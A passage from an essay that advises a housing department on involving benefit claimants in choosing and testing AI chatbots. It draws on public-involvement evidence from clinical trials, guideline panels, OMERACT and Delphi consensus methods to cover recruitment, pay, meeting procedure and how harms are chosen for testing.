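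Convenient recruitment channels narrow the group further. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) worked with over 100 disabled people to build a test of how language models harm disabled users. They recruited them through a network for disabled employees, which excluded disabled people without a job, who may depend most on public services. Recruiters also tend to return to people they know. In *The ultimate power play in research*, a commentary by patients, caregivers and researchers, Richards, Bowden and colleagues (2025) complain that the same well-known patients are invited again and again.

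How representative participants need to be depends on how the commissioner uses their input. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) recruited blind and low-vision people in the UK and residents of two Indian states through the research team's own networks. They treated participants as experts on their own experience and did not claim that they represented everyone like them. Recruiting this way is a sound basis for finding harms. If one blind tenant shows that a screen reader cannot read the chatbot's answers, the fault is real, however unusual the tenant. But the department cannot learn what most blind claimants want from that tenant alone.

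Commissioners can also judge how representative participants are by whether they agree with them. Wort and colleagues cite Knowles and colleagues' study of a health research partnership, in which researchers described public members as representing "the patient view" when those members supported the research and as unrepresentative when they challenged it. The housing department can guard against this by writing down, before the panel meets, which conclusions such a panel can support.

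The remaining method is to go through organisations that speak for a group, such as a tenants' union or a disability charity. An advice centre may have seen hundreds of refused claims and know which mistakes recur, which a claimant can't learn from one case. People who would ignore a letter from the department trust these organisations, which can also keep up the pressure after the panel has closed. The makers of Samiksha, an Indian test of health chatbots, turned to civil-society organisations for such reasons, but *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) notes that these groups often lack the resources for intensive work on AI evaluation.

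But an organisation has interests of its own. An advice charity that depends on a city grant may soften its criticism, and one whose advisers the chatbot could replace may oppose any chatbot. Richards and colleagues point out that people invited to speak for a marginalised community often hold a lot of power over it. Some spokespeople do not share the experience in question. In *A Systematic Review on Patient and Public Involvement in Research*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2026) examined 21 studies of children's speech, language and hearing difficulties and found that researchers involved parents and professionals more often than the children. A parent can describe a child's stammer well but be wrong about which treatment the child finds humiliating.

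### What the clinical trials show

Some of the best quantitative evidence on lived experience comes from medicine. In *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*, Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018) pooled studies that compared recruitment to clinical trials with and without help from patients or the public. Their main analysis covered seven randomised studies, in which lay people had mostly helped to write or present the information for patients. Involvement raised the odds of a patient joining by 16% (95% confidence interval 1% to 34%). If 100 out of 1,000 patients would have joined anyway, about 14 more would join with involvement, with a plausible range of 1 to 30.

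Crocker and colleagues then added 12 non-randomised studies and asked whether it mattered who had helped. When at least one of the people involved had lived experience of the disease, as a patient or carer, the odds of joining were 3.14 times as high as without involvement. When none of them did, the odds were 1.07 times as high, almost no effect. The difference was statistically significant (P=0.02). In the example of 1,000 patients, involving people with lived experience would bring in about 159 extra participants, compared with about six if nobody involved had it.

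That gap is too large to accept without question. All 12 non-randomised studies had a serious or critical risk of bias. The comparison is also between studies that varied in disease, country and method, so something else may explain the result. In 14 of the 19 studies, the involvement was combined with other changes, such as a new video or specially trained staff. If a study did not mention lived experience and its authors did not clarify, the reviewers assumed there was none. The reviewers also tested 11 characteristics of the studies, and only lived experience made a significant difference. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five. Crocker and colleagues call the finding exploratory and advise caution.

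Even a firm result would apply only to how many people join a trial. No study in the review tested the effect of involving patients in choosing a trial's question or design, which is the nearest equivalent to choosing what an AI evaluation measures. The review gives the housing department only a weak reason to prefer claimants to other lay people. A better reason is that claimants know of harms that the department does not.

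Two of the non-randomised studies are too weak for their exact figures to mean much, but they are useful as warnings about recruiting through organisations. In one, American churches tried to enrol African Americans with diabetes, and the odds of joining were less than half those among patients approached through the health system. The researchers suggested that people did not want their congregation to know about their illness. In the other, Catholic churches helped to recruit Mexican Americans at high risk of diabetes, and the odds of joining were more than 13 times those achieved with the researchers' own methods. The church partners in that study had devised the strategy themselves, and some were also at high risk of diabetes. A department that recruits through a tenants' association should consider whether claimants want their neighbours to know that they are on benefit.

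### How many people

A search for harms needs to reach many people. If a problem affects 5% of claimants, a random group of 24 has a 71% chance of including someone who has had it. The department would need 59 people to raise that chance to 95%, and about 300 people for a problem that affects 1%. It can reach that many cheaply through short interviews and past complaints. It can also look where it expects problems, since three blind claimants will reveal more about screen readers than 300 claimants picked at random.

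Joint decisions need a smaller group, because people have to hear and answer one another. In a two-hour meeting, 24 people get five minutes each and eight people get fifteen. Kim and colleagues first collected examples of harm in five one-hour workshops. Over 100 people took part, which left less than three minutes per person. A smaller group of disabled contributors and testing specialists then settled the categories together over five more sessions.

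Neither kind of meeting can measure opinion. If half of a random sample of 24 claimants prefer chatbot B, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. A survey of 400 would bring it down to five. So the department should never report that "most claimants" want something just because most of the panel does.

For the housing panel, 24 members is a reasonable compromise, since a group that size allows some variety and splits into three tables of eight. The places might be allocated as follows.

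| Characteristic | Places | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | At least 8, with two or more people each who are blind or partially sighted, are deaf, have a learning disability, or have a mental health condition | An answer can be true and still be unreadable, confusing or frightening |
| Language | At least 8 who would rather not deal with the department in its main language, with two or more for each of three languages | The chatbot may make more mistakes in some languages |
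| Household | 6 living alone, 6 lone parents, 6 couples, 6 lodgers or sharers | The rules differ between households, and lodgers are easy to forget |

The categories overlap, so a deaf lone parent who prefers another language counts towards all three. The table sets a minimum for each category because the panel cannot cover every combination. Four kinds of disability plus none, three minority languages plus the main one, and four household types already make 80 combinations. The minimum is two people per category because one may fall ill, and because a group tends to treat a lone deaf member as the voice of all deaf people. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe this as a common form of tokenism.

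To fill 18 of the places, the department could write to 2,000 people chosen at random from its records, including people whose claims it refused. An independent body would then draw lots among the volunteers within each group. Advice centres and food banks could help fill the other six places with people whom letters seldom reach, such as those who gave up on a claim. The organisations would advise the panel but have no vote.

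Even on a panel chosen for variety, most members can outvote the people the panel was meant to include. The mandate requires two-thirds of the votes, or 16 out of 24, to widen the question. If eight members are disabled, the other 16 can widen it without them, but the eight need the votes of eight other members. One remedy is to give each member four of the panel's 100 test cases to use as they like. A member who loses a vote about a harm could then still have the chatbots tested for it.

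### Pay

Published pay rates vary widely. Johnson and colleagues ran hour-long online workshops and paid £75 to participants in the UK and 500 rupees, about £4.50, to those in India. Even after adjusting for India's much lower prices, the British payment would buy roughly four times as much. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) also paid survey participants in India 500 rupees, but paid those in other regions only $10 or €10.

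People who rate AI outputs usually earn less than the British workshop participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) paid £9 an hour, which is below the UK's adult minimum wage. *Common to Whom?* (2026), a study of regional culture in India, paid $8, in line with its recruitment platform's standards. *Aya Model* (2024) paid 30 Canadian dollars, the usual rate at the AI company Cohere for complex work. Hamna and colleagues paid 10 rupees for each question written and 20 for each answer rated. Paying by the task penalises anyone who stops to think about a difficult case or needs longer because of a disability.

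Some researchers worry that generous pay makes it hard to say no. In a workshop that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe, participants said that people who need money to feed their families may have no real choice about handing over their data. This is a good argument against paying people to take risks, such as giving up private records, but it does not justify low pay, because people who need the money will then do the same work for less. When people in two countries do the same job for the same company, their pay should at least have similar buying power.

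The department should pay claimants the same rate for meetings as any other outside adviser, and also pay for their preparation and travel. At £25 an hour, 24 people working 25 hours each would cost £15,000 before interpreters and childcare. The department must also check how the payments would affect claimants' benefits. Extra income can reduce means-tested benefits, so a claimant could work 25 hours and end up little better off, or have to repay money later. The department should settle this in writing before anyone accepts.

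### Access, training and time

Johnson and colleagues described images in words for blind participants, but they held every session in English, even those with residents of Kerala and Tamil Nadu, which excluded people who speak only Malayalam or Tamil. The housing panel needs interpreters, papers in plain language and readable formats, and a way to take part without a computer. Remote meetings save travel, but the patients who helped Crocker and colleagues with their review said they had trouble following teleconferences.

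Training has to cover what members need for their decisions, such as how to read an error rate, but more training is not always better. *Evaluating Process and Outcomes of Public Involvement* (Wearn, Brennan‐Tovey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 British evaluations of public involvement in health and social care research. It quotes a researcher who asked public members, "Are you becoming professional researchers?" Experienced members may come to think like the researchers and stop challenging them. But a public partner in the same evaluation said that experience had given people the confidence to challenge researchers. A commissioner can get both fresh perspectives and confidence by mixing newcomers with experienced members and replacing some members each year.

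Short timetables often prevent teams from involving communities as they intended. The teams that Wort and colleagues studied had six weeks to find out whether a council's scheme could be evaluated and another six to write the research plan. They often worked in places where they knew nobody, on schemes already under way. Wearn and colleagues found that funders demanded public involvement but often did not fund it while researchers were planning the project. Members of the public then either join after the main choices have been made or work unpaid until the grant comes through. The three members of the public on Wearn's own team each spent 16 to 20 hours on the review, so a panel that must agree on harms and pass marks will need more than a couple of evenings.

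### What taking part can cost people

Wearn and colleagues found many benefits, including new skills and greater confidence, but also four kinds of harm. People met negative attitudes, including offensive remarks about gay people and ethnic minorities. They carried an emotional burden. Work on care homes, for example, brought back one person's "painful memories of homophobia". They were frustrated and disappointed, often because nobody told them what had happened to their ideas. And some felt further marginalised, especially when the materials were too technical. A participant in a study of poverty and mental health said of entering a room of academics, "you automatically feel back-footed as if you don't belong there".

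The review cannot show how common these harms are. Eighteen of the 19 evaluations were purely qualitative, none was designed to measure outcomes, and in more than half the data analysis was unclear or not rigorous. Many relied on public partners reflecting on a project alongside the researchers who ran it, which would have made it awkward to complain. People who had left in anger were probably less likely to contribute. The harms are therefore more likely to be underreported than exaggerated.

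A housing panel could easily cause all four. Its members will discuss debt and eviction in front of officials from the department that may have refused their claims. Some protections are easy to provide. Kim and colleagues limited rating sessions to between 60 and 90 minutes and let raters skip categories they found distressing. *Aya Model* describes similar opt-outs, along with mental health support. Members also need a way to complain to someone outside the department. Some complaints may be about other members, since Richards and colleagues report that patients sometimes bully one another.

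These measures do little for people who are tired of being consulted. Community members at the workshop reported by Venkatasubramanian and colleagues said that researchers kept asking them for unpaid advice, ignored it and never followed up. One had written a long, unpaid review of a paper about sex workers, explaining the harm it could do, but the paper came out with none of the suggested changes. Another described researchers who listed an organisation as a partner in a funding proposal without ever contacting it. Participants said that communities often know the harms already and want money spent on fixing them.

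The housing department should therefore read the complaints and consultation responses it already has before it recruits anyone. Its invitation can then list what claimants have asked for and what the city did about it. If the city did nothing, claimants should know that before they agree to take part.

### The right to refuse or leave

Most research ethics rules let participants withdraw, but this right is harder to use when the department commissioning the evaluation also pays the participant's rent. Claimants may fear that refusing an invitation, or criticising the chatbot, will count against their claim. An independent recruiter should not tell the department who refused, and the staff who decide claims should not know who is on the panel. Members who leave should keep their pay for work already done and should not have to give a reason. Some participants in the American workshop said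 they had felt unable to leave projects after their standing in them had declined.

Community groups can also have good reasons to refuse at the start. If the city has already chosen a supplier, or won't let the panel reject all three products, taking part may do little except lend the purchase legitimacy. A tenants' union may do more for its members by campaigning for extra telephone advisers. It may also object that the city, by asking for help choosing a chatbot, is assuming that it should have one.

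If a union declines to take part, the city may go ahead with more compliant volunteers, and nobody on the panel may then mention the deadline for challenging a refusal. The union would also be deciding for members who might have wanted to take part. It could instead publish its conditions, such as a veto and a public reply, and join if the city accepts them. That puts pressure on the city without giving up the seat too early.

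The department should publish how many people it invited, how many refused, and any reasons they gave, rather than just inviting more people until the seats are full. Crocker and colleagues note that involving patients early can lead researchers to abandon a trial. If most claimants who reply say they want a person on the telephone, the department should reconsider the purchase before it spends money on comparing chatbots.

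## Running discussions in which lay people have influence

Claimants who join the panel will have to agree on a list of harms with officials who know the benefit rules, have read the suppliers' documents and attend meetings as part of their job. The mandate stops the officials from overruling them, but claimants may still defer to people who seem to know more. Health services have long had the same problem, and a trial in Quebec studied it in a group that, much like the panel, had to choose what to measure.

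### The Quebec trial

Abitibi-Témiscamingue is a region of Quebec with about 145,000 people. In 2010 and 2011 its health authority required six local health centres to set priorities for improving the care of chronic diseases such as diabetes. Each centre had to choose from a list of 37 quality indicators, such as the percentage of family doctors who accept new patients. The centre's choices then went into its accountability contract with the authority.

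*Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues, 2014) reports a cluster-randomised trial of this exercise with 83 patients and 89 professionals. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole communities rather than individuals. The patients in all six communities first spent a day together. They described their experiences of care, heard about local services, and each voted for the five indicators they most wanted their community to adopt. The researchers then assigned three communities to choose indicators with patients and three to choose without patients.

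In the communities with patients, professionals saw the results of the patients' vote, and five or six patients joined them for two days of discussion. In the other communities, professionals also met for two days, with similar moderators and the same method, but without patients or the results of their vote.

The main outcome measure was agreement between patients and professionals. Boivin and colleagues ranked the 37 indicators by how many people in each group had chosen them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.69 with patients involved, and from 0.18 to 0.19 without them. The rise was therefore 0.41 points greater with patients involved (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58), which the researchers incorrectly call a 41% increase.

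The priorities also differed. Communities with patients gave more weight to access to primary care, support for self-care, patients' part in decisions about their treatment, and links with community organisations. Professionals working without patients preferred to reduce emergency visits, improve collaboration between healthcare organisations, and raise the technical quality of care for single diseases. Patients' second-highest priority was getting an appointment quickly, which no professional in the communities without patients chose. *Améliorer nos indicateurs* (Boivin, 2012), a set of slides on the project, quotes a professional from one of those communities admitting that their priorities had nothing to do with the public's. Those communities later asked to meet patients too.

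Involving patients cost $9,427 per community, which added 17% to the cost of the exercise, and reaching agreement took 10% longer. The 17% is fairly low because the total included professionals' salaries and the work of preparing the menu. The same sum would be a larger share for a project that spends less on experts.

The trial was small, with only six communities. These communities were also small and had strong support from the health authority, and Boivin and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's care improved. But the effect was large, and it is good evidence that patients who take part in the discussions can change what professionals decide to measure.

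### Why agreement is not the same as influence

Two groups can come to agree because one of them gives in. Suppose claimants and officials rank four harms that a chatbot might cause.

| Harm | Claimants' rank | Officials' rank |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | 1 | 1 |
| Answer that frightens people out of claiming | 2 | 4 |
| Answer too long to follow | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong office hours | 4 | 2 |

The correlation between these rankings is 0.2. It rises to 1 if either side adopts the other's ranking, even though claimants who adopt the officials' ranking have now put frightening answers last. To find out which side changed its ranking, the department has to compare each side's final ranking with its first.

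In Quebec, patients and professionals both changed their rankings. According to Boivin's slides, professionals raised quick appointments from 13th place to fourth. Patients raised support for self-care, which professionals had ranked third from the start, from 20th to first. Patients had ranked respect and empathy third, but professionals ranked them 16th at the start and 18th at the end. According to the trial report, patients also moved away from them.

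One possible reason is that patients came to value self-care support once somebody explained it, and had to drop another indicator because each person could choose only five. Another is that they may have found it awkward to complain about rudeness with doctors and nurses at the table. We can't tell from the trial which explanation is right, but the second should worry the housing department more, because some claimants will want to complain that the department has treated them with contempt and will have to do so to the department itself.

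Some of the shift may also have come from a change in who took part. Only 17 of the 83 patients went on to the joint discussions. Of these, 59% had been to college or university, compared with 42% of all the patients, and none had only a primary education, compared with 15%. The researchers had chosen them at random within groups, partly to balance income and health, so the difference in education may be chance. But if the earlier rankings cover everyone who voted and the later ones only these 17, patients changed their minds less than the figures suggest.

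The comparison between communities is better evidence of influence than the correlation, because professionals who met without patients had the same menu and the same two days but never came to favor quick appointments.

### Who writes the first list

The patients in Quebec could only choose from indicators that experts had already shortlisted. The trial's protocol, *Target for improvement* (Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues, 2011), describes how the researchers found 1,489 indicators, of which 801 met their criteria. They removed duplicates, and a panel of two doctors, two managers and an information specialist, but no patients, helped reduce the rest to 37. The panel rated each indicator on its relevance and on whether existing information systems could measure it.

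Somebody had to shorten the list, because nobody can discuss 801 indicators in a day. The cut was less drastic than it looks, since the researchers merged many related indicators into single items. But a rule that favours what existing systems can measure is not neutral. Under the same rule, before any claimant saw the list, the housing department would drop harms to people who never apply, because it has no records of them.

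The researchers tested the menu on a small group of patients and professionals, and added two items the group suggested, stress and links with community organisations. The second was later one of the indicators that communities with patients chose significantly more often than the others did. Professionals helped suggest it, so the credit doesn't belong to patients alone, but the experts had still left out an item that mattered to the result.

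Staff can also narrow the options to those they consider realistic. *Patient influence on general practice service improvement decision making* followed patient groups that used surveys to plan improvements at their doctors' practices. Staff limited the questions to things they thought they could change. The practices could act on the results, but one practice at first left out privacy at the reception desk, which mattered to patients.

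Even professionals can find it hard to work from a list that someone else has prepared. In *Unveiling the process behind quality indicator selection in Portuguese primary healthcare*, many participants said they weren't sure whether they were meant to help create the indicators or just endorse them. They had heard little about how the priority areas were set or the indicators selected. Claimants who receive a finished list of harms from the department would have even less information to work from.

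### Two panels on brain scans

An American experiment looked at an even earlier step, the choice of questions. The American Academy of Neurology was preparing a clinical guideline (recommendations for doctors) on amyloid PET scans, which show brain deposits typical of Alzheimer's disease but can't diagnose dementia by themselves. In *Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development*, Armstrong, Mullins and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned physicians to one of two panels of eight. One panel had only physicians. The other had four physicians and four patient representatives: a person with mild cognitive impairment, that person's spouse, the spouse of someone with dementia, and an advocate from the Alzheimer's Association.

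The panels drew up similar lists of benefits and harms but differed on which outcomes the guideline should examine. The panel of physicians asked whether a scan could accurately predict a later diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia. The panel with patient representatives asked whether a person would develop cognitive impairment within one, three, five, ten or fifteen years, and how fast they would decline. Physicians on that panel helped choose the time points. Someone deciding when to retire or move house needs to know roughly how long they have, and the patient had told the panel that he wanted the information to plan his life.

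Including patient representatives did not make the questions more patient-centred in every respect. The physicians-only panel proposed a question about the consequences of having a scan, including its cost and its effect on quality of life. The panel with patient representatives discussed the benefits and harms but decided not to make them a formal question.

The representatives had this effect even though they said little. Four professionals spoke 81% of the words on their panel, compared with 82% for four professionals on the other panel. The four representatives together spoke 14%. If everyone talked at the same speed, that is about 35 minutes of a meeting that lasted just over four hours, or nine minutes each. Physicians on the other panel who were not experts in the subject also spoke 14%, so the representatives' small share may have had more to do with their lack of expertise than with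 being patients.

The recordings suggest that the representatives needed only a few minutes to change what the experts thought the discussion was for, though the experts then did most of the talking. On the physicians-only panel, members introduced themselves by name, specialty and university. On the panel with representatives, the patient and the two spouses spoke first and described living with cognitive impairment, and the physicians then explained why they were there as well as who they were. That panel spent less time on the technical details of scanning and more on why families want a diagnosis. One caregiver, whose husband had seen seven doctors before getting a diagnosis, said it was better to know. The moderator replied that doctors don't like to order a test that won't change the treatment, and that it was helpful to hear how much patients valued certainty.

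There was only one panel of each kind, though, so a single persuasive physician could have produced the difference. Armstrong and colleagues also knew which panel was which when they analysed the transcripts. But their explanation is credible because the extra outcomes match what the representatives argued for.

A year later the two panels met together to agree on the final questions. Armstrong, Gronseth and colleagues (2019), in *Participation and consultation engagement strategies have complementary roles*, report that the four representatives spoke only 7.7% of the words this time. Even so, the panel kept a question they wanted, about people without symptoms, although many professionals opposed it and several commenters on the published draft said the guideline should not cover this group. The researchers had also surveyed 107 patients, caregivers and advocates, who rated the group as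 extremely important, while clinicians rated it low. One of the panel's methodologists asked how they could leave the question out after that survey.

This was a small concession because, as a moderator pointed out, asking the question did not commit the panel to recommending the scan, and the panel might well recommend against it. The housing department could likewise agree to test for frightening answers and then set a pass mark that every chatbot meets, so the mandate also requires the panel to approve the pass marks.

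The same project shows that a commissioner may learn little by posting a draft and inviting comments. Of the 54 people who responded, 35 were neurologists, and the researchers could identify only two as patients or members of the public.

### Who gets heard

Speaking time is a poor measure of influence, but people who never get to speak can't influence a discussion. Participants can find it hard to tell during a meeting whether someone is being shut out. *Impact of group structure and process on multidisciplinary evidence-based guideline development* describes a guideline group that worked well and whose members were mostly pleasant to each other. When the researchers counted contributions by speaker, they found that professional role and status had a marked effect on how much people said.

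The person running a meeting may not notice that some members contribute less than others. In *The process of developing evidence-based guidance in medicine and public health*, members of advisory groups made twice as many comments about unequal contributions as about equal ones. One health professional described a hierarchy with hospital doctors near the top and patient representatives probably at the bottom. The chairs, whose job included giving everyone a chance to contribute, were more likely than other members to think that everyone did. A facilitator for the housing panel should therefore have someone record who speaks and for how long, and should check the figures at each break.

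Lay people share the talking more evenly when they are mostly among themselves. *Evaluating community deliberations about health research priorities* covers 47 professionally facilitated groups in Michigan, with 519 people from minority and underserved communities, in which participation was well distributed. Members learned more about health disparities but not about health research, so a preparation day probably has to teach technical matters directly if members will need them.

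### What gave patients influence

Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues (2014) published a separate analysis of the Quebec meetings in *The Milbank Quarterly*. They filmed 14 one-day meetings, had two observers take notes, and traced how patients affected the priorities. They attribute the differences in patients' influence to credibility, legitimacy and power.

A person has credibility when the others believe that they know something useful. Patients gained it from experience of illness or of caring for someone, from the preparation day, and from data about their community. A claimant who says that deadlines are confusing is easier to dismiss than one who can add that 60 of the 300 people interviewed for the evaluation had missed a deadline.

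Legitimacy concerns whether a person can speak for others. It came from recruiting a balanced group and letting patients draw on each other's experience. The patient groups in general practices were reluctant at first to decide on behalf of other patients, but became more confident once they had survey results to work from. For the housing panel, the wider interviews should therefore finish before the joint discussions begin, so that members can use them.

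Boivin and colleagues found that small-group discussion, the wider consultation of patients and a moderator who focused on how the group worked together all helped to reduce the gap between professionals' and patients' power to affect the decision. Involving the main decision-makers in designing the process also built support for it.

This analysis is useful for planning, but it doesn't show which ingredients were necessary. Only three communities discussed their priorities with patients, and all three had the preparation day, the moderator and the consultation. The researchers could compare influence between meetings, but not between prepared and unprepared patients.

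### Whose votes count

The patients in Quebec had little formal power. The protocol planned for nine professionals and six patients at the first joint meeting, with a vote if they could not reach consensus, so the professionals could have outvoted the patients every time. Managers and senior clinicians made the final choice at the second meeting, which was planned for ten professionals and two patients, who were there to answer questions and help. Whatever influence the patients had came from persuasion and from the patients' vote, which the professionals had seen.

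Other bodies give lay people a vote. *Redefining legitimacy in Canadian drug assessment policy* describes committees that advise on which drugs public insurance should cover. Their lay members present the submissions from patient groups, discuss the evidence with the technical members and vote on the recommendation. But a vote gives lay members little influence if they are a small minority. *Designing and Implementing Deliberative Processes for Health Technology Assessment*, the report of an international task force, says that such bodies need to decide whose votes count and how much weight they carry.

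The housing mandate settles this by requiring the panel's approval, so claimants should vote separately. Officials would join the discussion and could persuade claimants, but they could not outvote them. However, claimants who know they can refuse have less reason to listen, and the two sides may bargain instead of trying to learn from each other. In Quebec, both sides changed their minds without either having a veto. Mixed tables reduce this risk, which is smaller for the panel than the risk of being outvoted on harms that only claimants suffer.

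### A procedure for the housing panel

The Quebec trial compared meetings that had prepared patients and the results of their vote with meetings that had no patients. It did not test each step separately. The professionals who met without patients also had moderators and voted before they talked, so the trial provides no evidence for either practice. The table lists what the housing department could do and what supports each step.

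| Step | What the department would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open the first list | Ask members to write down harms before they see the department's list, then show them every harm it considered and why it dropped any | Experience. An item added after the Quebec pilot later mattered, but the trial did not compare different menus |
| Gather wider evidence | Give members the results of interviews with several hundred claimants | Comparative, but only as part of the Quebec package. Armstrong and colleagues' survey and the general practice groups also support it |
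| Prepare claimants alone | Hold a full day without officials before the joint meetings | Comparative, but only as part of the Quebec package |
| Vote privately before discussion | Have each member choose five harms on paper | Experience. All six Quebec communities did this |
| Include several lay members | Put eight claimants and two officials at each of three tables | Comparative for four to six lay members against none. Neither experiment tried a single lay member |
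| Use a neutral facilitator | Let the panel and the department choose one together | Experience. All six Quebec communities had one |
| Vote privately again | Compare the result with the first vote before settling the list | Experience. In Quebec this was how the researchers measured change |

On the preparation day, members would first talk about their own dealings with the benefit system, as the Quebec patients talked about their care. They would then try the three chatbots and learn how to read an error rate. An adviser from outside the department could answer technical questions. Members would first vote at the end of the day, before they heard which harms the officials think important. This vote would record what claimants wanted before anyone tried to change their minds.

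The pilot in Quebec led to some practical changes that cost almost nothing. The researchers wrote out exactly what participants had to do, planned the seating so that patients and professionals would mix, and prepared prompts to help the groups when they got stuck. They also invited extra patients in case some dropped out. The department could borrow the order of introductions from the American experiment, with claimants speaking first and officials then saying why they are there. No claimant should have to tell a personal story, though, since some will not want to describe an eviction to strangers.

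A single lay member would be in a much weaker position, because nobody else could confirm that a problem is common. Boivin and colleagues note that committees chaired by professionals often have just one or two patient representatives, with no structured preparation. They suggest this may help explain why involvement has had mixed results elsewhere.

After the joint discussion, the facilitator would compare the two votes. Suppose 15 of the 24 members chose "answers that make claimants feel like cheats" in the first vote and only four did in the second. The members would then meet for an hour without the officials, and the facilitator would ask what had changed their minds. They may have learned that all three chatbots use the same polite template, in which case dropping the harm makes sense. Or an official may have said that tone is impossible to measure, which is no reason to drop the harm,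 because working out how to measure it is the test writers' job. Members would take a final vote on any harm that had lost this much support.

At six hours a day, the preparation day and two days of joint discussion would take about 18 of each member's 25 paid hours. That leaves only seven hours for pass marks, test cases and reading. If the department wants the panel to do all of this properly, 40 hours each is more realistic. At £25 an hour, the extra 15 hours for each of the 24 people would cost £9,000.

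## Deciding which harms count

After the preparation day and the joint discussions, claimants and officials may still disagree about whether a harm belongs in the test. The department then needs a rule for turning their ratings into a list of harms to test. Medical researchers face the same problem when they decide which outcomes clinical trials should measure. The clearest case of patients changing a list of outcomes comes from rheumatology.

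### How arthritis trials came to measure fatigue

OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology) is an international network that agrees on what trials in rheumatic diseases should measure. It held its first conference in 1992, after two of its leaders noticed that European and North American trials in rheumatoid arthritis used different measures, which made the results hard to combine. Doctors and research methodologists chose the seven items on the resulting list, known as the core set: pain, tender joints, swollen joints, physical function, X-rays, and the overall opinions of the patient and of the clinician.

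Patients first took part in 2002, when 11 patients from seven countries joined 46 other participants in a workshop (Kirwan, Heiberg and colleagues, 2003). The patients identified fatigue, disturbed sleep and a reduced sense of well-being as important effects of the disease, but the core set covered none of these. The organisers had found the patients through personal contacts. They thought this helped to bring in people who could contribute in unfamiliar surroundings, but accepted that later conferences should include patients from a wider range of backgrounds.

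That year the conference voted for more research instead of adding fatigue to the list, and two years later it agreed only that fatigue might deserve consideration, according to *Incorporating the patient perspective into outcome assessment in rheumatoid arthritis*. Researchers meanwhile had to find out what patients meant by fatigue and whether anyone could measure it. In focus groups that Kirwan and Hewlett describe in *Patient perspective workshop*, patients said that this fatigue was overwhelming, unlike normal tiredness, and affected every part of life. A literature search found 23 scales for measuring it. Six had enough evidence to pass the OMERACT filter, the network's test of whether a measure is truthful, can detect differences and is practical to use.

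The decision came in 2006, at a conference workshop where 20 of the 80 participants were patients. *Patient Perspective* (Kirwan, Minnock and colleagues, 2007) reports that the workshop also examined whether fatigue merely duplicated the existing measures. For each measure, the researchers calculated how much of its variation the others could not predict, and converted these amounts into shares of the total. Fatigue's share was between 13% and 27% in three sets of data. In the largest, which had 1,043 patients and eight measures, fatigue contributed 13% and pain only 5%. Nobody concluded from pain's low share that trials should stop measuring it. The calculation could show that fatigue added information, but not how much it mattered to patients.

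In the final vote, 89% agreed that trials should measure fatigue "whenever possible", in addition to the core set. The vote came four years after patients had raised fatigue and 14 years after the first conference. The wording was weaker than a requirement, though Kirwan and de Wit (2011), in *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT*, describe fatigue as part of the core set and say that trials now measure it widely. The change to the list is on record, but Kirwan helped to convene the workshops and de Wit attended them from a Dutch patients' league, so both had reason to think well of the results.

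Fatigue also had to meet a standard that the original items had not faced when they were added, because the OMERACT filter dates from 1998. The housing department could apply the same double standard without noticing. Its officials might ask claimants to prove that frightening answers can be measured, while nobody asks whether "accuracy" has a settled definition. The department can't spend four years on the question either. It can follow what Kirwan and colleagues recommended for fatigue and start measuring with the adequate tools available, then improve them later.

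Patients needed a good deal of help to take part. Kirwan and de Wit say that patients needed to know before the conference what it was for and what others expected of them. They also needed training and encouragement during it, and clear rules on matters such as confidentiality and relations between patients and doctors. At the first workshop, the patients held an unscheduled meeting and decided to write their own report. By the last session, one was asking for the microphone to correct a senior researcher. OMERACT has also had time to build up experience. In *What Has Been the Effect on Trial Outcome Assessments*, de Wit, Abma and colleagues count 58 patients at six conferences since 2002. A housing panel that meets for one purchase will have no experienced members to teach the others.

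### Rating outcomes in rounds

Researchers in many other fields now produce core outcome sets, each an agreed minimum list of results that every trial in a disease should measure. Researchers can still measure other things, but without a core outcome set, trials are hard to compare. Young and Bagley (2016), in *Including patients in core outcome set development*, cite a review of exercise as a treatment for depression in which 37 trials measured depression, but only six measured adverse effects and three measured quality of life.

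Most groups use a Delphi survey to agree on the set. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. Participants never meet during the survey, and nobody knows who gave which rating, so a confident consultant can't dominate. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017), the standard guide to the subject, describes the usual steps.

1. The researchers draw up a long list of outcomes from published trials and, ideally, from interviews with patients.
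2. Participants rate each outcome from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 means that it has limited importance, 4 to 6 that it is important but not critical, and 7 to 9 that it is critical. They can usually suggest additions.
3. Everyone receives a summary of the ratings, with a reminder of their own, and rates the outcomes again. There are normally two or three rounds.
4. Representatives of each group meet to discuss the results and vote on the final set.

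A common rule puts an outcome in the set if at least 70% of participants rate it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rate it 1 to 3. It leaves an outcome out if those proportions are reversed, and anything else counts as no consensus. Williamson, Altman and colleagues (2012) explain in *Developing core outcome sets for clinical trials* that a majority should consider the outcome critical and only a small minority unimportant. They admit that the exact thresholds are somewhat subjective. It matters more that researchers fix the thresholds before they see any ratings, since otherwise they could choose ones that produce the list they wanted.

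The summary that participants see between rounds also affects the result. If it gives only an overall average, officials will not learn that claimants rated a harm far higher than officials did. The handbook by Williamson and colleagues reports randomised comparisons in which patients and professionals saw either their own group's ratings or both groups' ratings. The two groups agreed more closely when they saw both. As in the Quebec trial, closer agreement could mean that one group gave in, so some researchers now ask participants why they changed a rating.

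People also drop out between rounds, and those in a small minority may be the most likely to leave. If they do, the final round shows more agreement than there was in the original group. If the six claimants who care most about interpreters stop replying after the first round, the department should find out why before it announces a consensus.

### Two lists for children's appendicitis

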